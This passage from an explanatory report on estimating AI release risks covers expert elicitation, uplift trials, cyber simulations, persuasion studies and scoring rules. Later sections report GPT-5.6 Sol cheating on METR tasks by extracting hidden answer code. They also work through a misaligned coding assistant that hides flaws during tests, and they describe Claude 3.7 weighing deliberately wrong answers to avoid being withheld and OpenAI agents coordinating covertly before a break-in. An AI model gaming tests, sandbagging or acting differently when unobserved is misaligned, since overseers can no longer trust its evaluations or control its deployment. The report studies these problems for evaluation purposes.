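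The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder. Part of this difference is arithmetic, as the SaferAI team recognises. A step that succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate, whereas the number of gangs could grow tenfold. But expected damage is the product of all the factors, so the disagreement about quantities carries through to the result. That disagreement is also widest for highly capable systems, which pre-release estimates are most likely to concern.

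The team checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average, as someone who takes colleagues' disagreement seriously presumably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. Some experts seem to have adjusted their confidence sensibly, and others hardly at all. This check does not test calibration, because the whole group could be wrong.

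Some experts also made clear mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it. Another gave identical answers for all five capability levels of one factor. These mistakes matter because there were only nine experts, and each supplies a ninth of the final distribution.

### AI models in place of experts

There was too little expert time to repeat this exercise for the other eight cyber models, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied those estimates. It took on five roles, each with a detailed profile, such as a "red team operator" who simulates attacks on large companies. In each role, Claude analysed the benchmark task, proposed an estimate, checked it for too much or too little confidence, and gave a final figure with reasons. It did this for only one round because a second had made little difference in early experiments.

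On the ransomware model, the AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The AI estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did and expressed less uncertainty, especially about very capable systems. They sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task, even though they were told in the prompt that the stronger system could do both.

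The close agreement among the simulated experts is weak evidence that they were right, because one model played all five. Their estimates reflect the same training and blind spots, so they are closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

Asking an AI model to judge AI risk is also circular. Claude Sonnet 4.5's own Cybench score defined the "AI of October 2025" in these models, so it was estimating how much criminals would gain from a system about as capable as itself. Its low figures may have an innocent explanation, since it discounted high Cybench scores on the fair grounds that the benchmark consists only of competition puzzles. But a developer decides how to train its model to talk about AI risk, so an estimator who relies on that model to assess the same developer's next release is no longer fully independent.

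In the SaferAI team's tests, its AI estimator could tell hard Cybench tasks from easy ones, generally predicted more risk from more capable AI, adjusted its estimates sensibly for stronger attackers and defenders, and agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. These tests mostly show that the answers are coherent. Even the agreement with experts doesn't establish accuracy, partly because nobody knows how accurate the experts are and partly because the model learned from what people like them have written.

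Forecasting questions with known outcomes offer a harder test. Chen, Jacobs and colleagues built ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, for this purpose. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, claimed that AI models had matched superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, and that these tend to have the shortest time horizons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. Skill at predicting next month's commodity prices may not carry over to estimating how many new gangs an AI system will attract.

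An estimator could reduce the circularity by using models from several developers, publishing the prompts, and having human experts answer a random sample of the same questions.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The largest published elicitation on AI and biological weapons covered a whole catastrophe rather than the separate steps leading to it. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then under thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities. The experts' medians below come from the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

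| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening by DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar. Each epidemic in question kills more than 100,000 people, so an increase from 0.3% to 1.5% amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000).

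This increase does not measure the uplift from any particular model, because a world in which AI matches top virologists probably differs in other ways too, such as having better AI tools for designing proteins, and experts may have taken those differences into account. The second and third rows are also hard to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus seems a far greater change than passing a test, yet the median risk estimate for it is slightly lower. Some respondents may have been reacting to the general idea of dangerous AI more than to the stated capability.

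The median expert estimated that the safeguards would remove almost nine-tenths of the increase, but this estimate was for all the measures combined. AI companies would have to keep their most capable models closed, so that people could not download and modify them, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round safeguards. The law would also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A developer could not claim the whole reduction for its own safeguards if governments had not imposed this screening.

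The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested existing models. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025. That was about two months after the survey ended and at least five years earlier than the median forecast.

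Taken literally, the study then implied a yearly risk of about 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a different panel later in 2025, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Differences between the panels may explain some of the discrepancy. Still, it is a reason for caution about estimating the risk from a new capability using answers experts gave before it arrived, as SaferAI's curves do. Experts may interpret a test result differently when they can see the system that achieved it.

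*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation GovAI, reaches figures of a similar size by reasoning from capability tests. It estimates the yearly risk of an epidemic from a lone attacker at 0.15% without the extra AI capability and 1.0% with it, while GovAI's web page for the report gives 0.1% and 0.6%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute also helped to run, so the similarity lends the larger study only modest support.

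### Forecasters' track records

The later panel also forecast the result of a laboratory trial, which allows a direct comparison of different kinds of forecaster. The trial compared novices who had only the internet with novices who also had AI models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the forecasts with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

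| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The 30 biosecurity experts came between the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant by the usual standard, though the ordering held in more than three-quarters of the resampled data sets. The virologists' main error was to overestimate how well novices would do without AI. On the uplift, which matters most for a release decision, they were only slightly further from the result than the superforecasters were. (Subtracting one median from another is a rough measure, but it is enough to cast doubt on a simple ranking of the two groups.)

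Forecasters therefore expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, and to help novices in a laboratory much more than it did. These errors are opposite, so an estimator can't correct both by moving every forecast in the same direction. Two cases can't establish a general pattern, but if there is one, AI will pass such tests sooner than experts expect, and passing them will be weaker evidence of practical help than experts assume.

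The trial result changed opinions about catastrophe only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, their median rose to 0.7%. Their forecasts also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's answers by then, so conformity may explain this as much as learning does.

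The Forecasting Research Institute has also been running a three-year series of surveys on AI progress more generally, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel has also forecast the "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR measures, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. These forecasts may be impossible to score, because METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable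 with its current tasks.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists, forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But they disagreed about the distant future. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* shows that superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. Their equal accuracy on near-term questions gives no reason to prefer either group's view of that risk. The institute hopes to learn more about the link between short-run accuracy and long-run views when its questions about 2030 resolve.

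### Scoring rules and rare events

Comparisons like these need a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. A rule is "proper" if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes and reports a 70% chance that ransomware losses will rise next year scores 0.09 if they rise and 0.49 if they don't.

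| Probability reported | Score if losses rise | Score if they don't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Because the rule squares the errors, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Without squaring, a forecaster who believed 70% would have an expected score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Lower scores are better, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

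A forecaster who honestly reports the risk of a rare catastrophe may wait a lifetime to be rewarded with a better score. Suppose one person says that the yearly risk of an epidemic is 1.5%, another says 0.3%, and the first is right. In every year without an epidemic, the second gets the better Brier score (0.000009 against 0.000225, where lower is better). The chance of twenty such years in a row is 74%, so the worse forecaster would probably be ahead after two decades. Changing the scoring rule wouldn't solve this, because there would still be too few epidemics to learn from. Someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right should, after twenty years without an epidemic, favour the lower one by only about 56 to 44.

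One partial remedy is to score people on hundreds of unrelated rare events, since some of those will happen. This would show whether their 1% forecasts come true about 1% of the time, although someone who is well calibrated on earthquakes and bank failures may still be wrong about AI.

For distant or vaguely defined outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute has tried asking panelists to predict their panel's later judgment. One question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The organisers can score the answer against the panel's eventual choices, but it is not the probability of slow progress. A panelist who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects a third of colleagues to judge otherwise, should answer 67% for "slow". The institute revised its report after critics pointed out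 that it had confused the predicted share of panelists with the probability of the outcome.

### Market and insurance prices

An estimator could instead use a prediction market, where people have money at stake. Traders buy a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. Some evidence suggests that these prices are hard to beat. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from markets and gives forecasters the current price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the results for 527 forecasters as of August. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly did better after a correction for the number of tests. The median superforecaster was one of the two that came closest. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the post gives the full method and links to the code, so others can repeat the calculation.

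This is a good reason to use market prices for near-term questions that many people trade on. It doesn't extend to rare catastrophes, because traders have little reason to correct a wrong price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens within ten years costs 3 cents, and a trader believes the true chance is 1%. To bet against it, the trader must set aside 97 cents for ten years, for an expected gain of about 2%. A bank deposit at 4% interest would earn 48% over the same period. The price could therefore stay at three times the trader's estimate for years. Traders who think the price is too low may not be able to collect or spend their winnings after a sufficiently large disaster.

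A prediction market could forecast harm conditional on a developer releasing a particular model. But developers are more likely to release models that did well in safety tests, so the price would partly reflect the good test results traders expect before a release, rather than only the harm the release would cause.

Insurance premiums come from firms that lose money when they underestimate risk, but a premium also covers costs, profit and the capital held against bad years. An insurer might charge $3 million for a policy with an expected loss of $2 million. If the policy pays at most $10 million, its price doesn't reflect losses above that amount. Policies also exclude some important risks. Since 2023, for example, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks. And because insurers set prices largely from past claims,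 their prices will tend to be slow to reflect the risks of a new AI system.

Insurers' claims records are probably more useful to an estimator than their premiums. For the ransomware model, claims records could improve the baseline figure for damage per successful attack. There are no claims for an AI-enabled epidemic, and no market price or premium for one has ever been tested.

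## Controlled tests and trials with human participants

Experiments can replace some of this judgement with measurement. Capability tests, such as the attacks on a practice network in the break-in example, show what an AI system can do by itself. In an uplift trial, researchers give people a task, let only some of them use the AI system, and compare the two groups' results. The trial measures how much more often people succeed with the system, which is closer to the input required for a risk model.

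Tests of a model on its own can overstate or understate how much it helps people in trials. A model may answer virology questions better than experts and still be little help to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. A model that can't finish an attack alone may still save a skilled criminal weeks of tedious work. Uplift trials usually assign participants at random to work with or without the AI system, because people who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more determined. Any difference between the randomly assigned groups that is larger than chance would produce is then probably due to the AI system.

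### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The forecasters who expected AI to help novices in a laboratory were predicting the result of a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They gave 76 participants internet access with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

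Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is common in gene therapy and is not known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from, and the team had registered its main outcome in advance.

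That outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, and these were the success rates the forecasters had tried to predict. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but this difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each of 21 steps.

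Because so few people finished, the team pooled the results for all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison, although other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates.

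### What an estimator can infer from the trial

The trial does not rule out uplift from the models. The 95% interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the lower rates that occurred, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

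The trial provides evidence against very large effects. An estimator who had assumed that mid-2025 models make novices ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks should lower that figure considerably. In a risk model where a novice has a 5% chance of completing some laboratory step (an invented figure), the pooled estimate would raise the chance to 7.1%, with a range of 3.7% to 13.1%. The estimator should keep the whole range, including the part below 5%, where AI lowers the novice's chance. For a project with three such steps, cubing the pooled ratio would be wrong. That would give a ratio of 2.9, whereas the team's model put the ratio for the three core tasks at only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

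The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one project, as a real attempt would, and AI might help more or less with these steps than with bench work. The participants were novices, and trained biologists may be better at spotting the models' mistakes. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because much laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe.

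The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Most of the trial used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released several newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. A trial like this could replace a guess with a measurement at one point on SaferAI's curves, which relate test scores to real-world effects. It can't show how steeply the curve rises beyond that point, which someone assessing the next model most needs to know.

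A later trial applied the same approach to cyber attacks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, about half of them using AI tools, attempted challenges such as finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND grouped participants by skill, which suits risk models that treat new and existing attackers separately.

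### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI builds imitation networks and lets AI systems attack them on their own, because it would be unethical to run a trial in which criminals attack real companies. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

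| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |

Models often completed many of the steps even in failed attempts. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. The later version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

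Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The two versions of Mythos Preview are checkpoints, which are copies of the same model saved at different points in its training. An estimator who tests an early checkpoint may therefore be describing a weaker system than the one the developer releases. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, some people who judged Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks relied on tests of the earlier version. Others used benchmarks that could not show a difference because both models scored close to the maximum.

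The simulated networks are also easier targets than most real ones. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, much of the usual security software is missing, and actions that would set off alarms have no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Even slight vigilance could greatly reduce the success rate of a 32-step attack. Suppose defenders have a 2% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. The attack would then have a 52% chance of getting through all 32 steps (0.98 to the power of 32), which would reduce a success rate of 60% to 31%. With a 5% chance at each step, the rate would fall to 12%. These figures are invented, and they assume that the model would keep attacking just as noisily. A model that had to avoid alarms might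 learn to work more quietly, though more slowly. A 12% success rate may also be enough for a criminal who can cheaply attack a hundred companies.

AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulations. It has also used several models to help its staff look for weaknesses in a real, defended system, its own cloud environment. In two weeks, they found a flaw that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. This shows that models can find weaknesses in real systems better than a simulation would, but AISI's engineers guided the work and did not have to avoid detection.

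### Persuasion experiments

Experiments can measure a social effect more directly when it is a change in what ordinary people think or do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026 with almost 7,000 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI model about something unrelated.

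| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they achieved | AI's additional change |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the proposals themselves, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. After further coaching, in which 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by about four points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short and as slow as the debaters', its advantage disappeared. That advantage seems to come mostly from how much information the AI can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted.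 Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

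The effects faded, however. In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

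Estimators should therefore choose carefully which figure to use in an impact estimate. If a campaign used AI to talk to 1% of voters, and the conversations had the same effect as those in the experiment, average opinion among all voters would differ by about 0.02 points some months later (1% of 1.9). If the conversations took place the day before a vote, 0.13 points would be a better guess. Neither figure measures changes in votes, because people can agree more with a policy without changing whom they vote for. The experiments did not measure how many people would talk to a campaign's chatbot for 14 minutes without being paid, which probably matters more than any of these percentages. They also did not test whether repeated conversations, such as those of people who talk to a chatbot every day, would build up a lasting effect.

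### Three results from one test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when nobody disputes what happened in a test, the score depends on the counting rules. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to find its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR set more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in this way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

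| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement, and values above 270 hours are far beyond what tasks of up to a day can measure. AISI calculates from METR's results that time horizons on software tasks have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. A factor of 24 is about four and a half doublings, so changing the scoring rule makes as much difference as about 19 months of progress at that rate.

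There are reasonable arguments for each rule. Treating cheating as failure makes sense if the estimate concerns useful work, because a company that wants working software gets nothing from a program that only appears to pass its tests. But finding hidden code and exploiting flaws in a computer system are abilities a hacker would want from the model. Using the 11.3 hours to estimate cyber risk would mean counting evidence of a dangerous ability as a sign that the model lacks it. Leaving out the cheating attempts seems like a compromise, but it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

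The effect of this choice on a risk estimate depends on the risk model. If each doubling of the time horizon added 10% to expected damage, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would increase the damage by about 55%. If each doubling added 50%, the damage would be more than six times as high. METR did not use the three values to reach its conclusion. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

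### Capability elicitation

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. Capability elicitation is the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to get a model's best performance. An important part is how much computing the model may use on each attempt. Testers usually limit this by capping the tokens (pieces of text, typically shorter than a word) that the model reads and writes.

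In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from AISI, measured what happens when testers give models far more tokens than usual and let them submit many answers to the same problem.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
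| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models and benchmarks, so an estimator can't correct for a low token limit by adding a standard number of points. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models also tended to benefit more from high limits, so tests that keep the same low limit may increasingly understate what the latest models can do.

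AISI sometimes accepts this problem on purpose. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks the length of cyber tasks they can complete, partly because recent models succeed so often without the limit that it can't calculate a time horizon. The limit is sensible for comparing models over time, but an estimator who needs to know what a well-funded attacker could do should not use time horizons measured under it.

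Generous testing can also overstate what users will get. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of up to 999 submissions was correct. This suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again, better than medical advice, where a patient who receives several answers may not know which one is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the testers told models whether each answer was correct, and only 9 when they didn't. The novices in the laboratory trial were even further from ideal conditions. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. An estimate of the risk from novices working alone should include this inexperience, but the trial probably understates the uplift for a skilled group.

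Better elicitation can also raise the baseline against which a new model is compared. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes teams that used frontier models to look for flaws in government software. The teams got the best results by giving models narrow tasks within a structured process, and many models performed about equally well with a good set-up. If attackers can get similar results from an older model that is already available, releasing a newer one adds less risk than the difference in the models' basic test scores suggests.

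An estimator can allow for imperfect elicitation by updating the probability that a model has an ability after each test, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a strength of Bayesian methods. Suppose the estimator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out some attack, and that a test would reveal this ability 70% of the time if it existed. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to 23% (0.15 ÷ 0.65). If a weaker test would reveal the ability only 40% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 38%. A success on either test would show that the model has the ability, provided it did not cheat. Failures are therefore much harder to interpret than successes, and repeating a weak test won't help much if it misses the ability for the same reason every time.

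### Evaluation awareness

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. A model could similarly avoid misbehaving until after its release, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to work out what a test can still show about such a model. Their argument assumes only that the model acts as if it were planning, not that it has desires or consciousness.

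In their example, a company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 test tasks and releases it only if it writes no code with security flaws. Users then give it 10,000 tasks. The company fears that the assistant may be misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developer did not intend, in this case to insert flaws into users' code. If it inserted a flaw in 1% of tasks at random, it would have about a 0.004% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so passing would be excellent evidence that it was safe.

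An assistant that planned ahead would be more careful. Suppose it can't distinguish tests from real use and inserts a flaw with the same probability p in every task. A higher p produces more flaws after release but makes release less likely. The expected number of flaws is proportional to p × (1 − p)^1000, which is greatest when p is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the assistant has a 37% chance of passing and would insert about ten flaws if released. The tests are still useful, since they usually catch the assistant and force it to behave well most of the time.

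Tests stop being useful if real tasks sometimes contain something that could not appear in a test. Suppose, using an invented figure in the same framework, that one real task in a hundred contains such a sign, and that tests otherwise look just like real tasks. The assistant's best plan is then to write secure code until it sees a sign. It is certain to pass the tests and will insert about 100 flaws after release, whether there are 1,000 tests or 2,000. With 1,000 tests, this strategy is best whenever more than about one real task in a thousand contains a sign.

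| What the misaligned assistant does | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Flaws in 10,000 real tasks if released |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts flaws at random in 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 100 |
| Plans, but can't distinguish tests from real use | 37% | 10 |
| Plans, and recognises 1% of real tasks | 100% | 100 |
| Plans, and recognises every real task | 100% | 10,000 |

These results depend on simple assumptions, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating them as predictions. The company in the example learns nothing after release, whereas a real developer might notice the first few flaws and withdraw the assistant. Still, the results show that adding more tests of the same kind may provide no extra assurance. Tests of ability keep some value even in the worst case, because a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks, so a success shows the minimum it can do. A failure doesn't show the limit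 of what it can do, because the model may be hiding an ability.

The evidence that models recognise tests is clearer than the evidence of how often they do. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 was told that a high biology score would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, the model planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that the situation seemed to be a test of its honesty and answered correctly. The team considered models' scores on tests of such awareness still unimpressive in mid-2025. A year later, METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not report how often this occurred.

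Even a precise figure for how often a model recognises tests would be hard to use. Testers usually learn that a model has recognised a test from its written reasoning, so they miss any recognition it doesn't write down. Recognising a test also doesn't necessarily lower a score, as the case of Claude 3.7 shows. An estimator would need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it believes a situation is real, which requires tests that the model can't tell from real use. Better AI will help testers build such tests, but it will also be better at recognising them as tests.

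Good behaviour in tests can therefore become harder to interpret as models improve. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, ordinary tests before release cannot rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

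## What systems already in use show about the next release

Records of ordinary use avoid one weakness of tests, since nobody has staged the situations in them. A developer that has sold a chatbot for a year knows what people ask it, how often it misbehaves and, to some extent, what harm followed. An estimator can start from those figures and adjust them for the next system. In the simplest version,

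expected incidents = incidents per conversation with the old system × expected conversations with the new one.

In an invented example, people held 100 million conversations with the old system last year, and victims reported 12 frauds involving it. If the developer expects 300 million conversations with the new system, the estimate at the same rate is 36 reported frauds. If victims report only a third of frauds, the estimated total is 108.

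This assumes that both systems lead to fraud at the same rate per conversation, which is reasonable if the new one is only slightly better. But if only the new system can run a whole fraud unsupervised, there were no cases of that kind in the past year, and zero would be a poor forecast.

### Usage data and incident records

Developers hold most of the usage data. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), outsiders studying deployed systems have only piecemeal incident databases, user conversations that are old or heavily aggregated, and public tests of models. WildChat, one of the few public collections, contains a million conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their transcripts. These volunteers may well use a chatbot differently from paying customers.

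Incident records are also limited because somebody has to notice an incident and decide to publish it. In May 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI began coordinating with each other on a public wiki. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that a wiki moderator spotted the traffic in June and started deleting it, and that the editing stopped the day after visits from OpenAI's network began. OpenAI had not published the incident when outside researchers detected it, according to TNW, another news site. The company explained that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question".

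A count of published incidents made in June would have missed this one. In July, other OpenAI agents coordinated through a hidden message board before breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The count also changes with reporting habits. If companies start disclosing twice the share of their incidents, it doubles even if their systems behave as before.

### Economic impact as share times saving

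For economic effects, the records are fuller and there is a standard formula:

productivity gain = share of economic activity affected × average cost saving.

If tasks that account for 10% of the economy become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with about 2% fewer resources.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took 19.9% of economic activity to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of that within ten years, so AI would affect 4.6% of the economy. He put the saving in labour costs at 27%, which is 14.4% of the tasks' total cost because labour makes up a little over half of it. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. He lowered this to 0.53% because the remaining tasks would probably be harder for AI than those in early experiments.

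His inputs reflect the AI available at the time. The 27% is the average from two experiments, one on writing with an early version of ChatGPT and one on customer support with an older model, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. The next table keeps his formula but changes his assumptions. The 80% figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's main figures | 0.66% |
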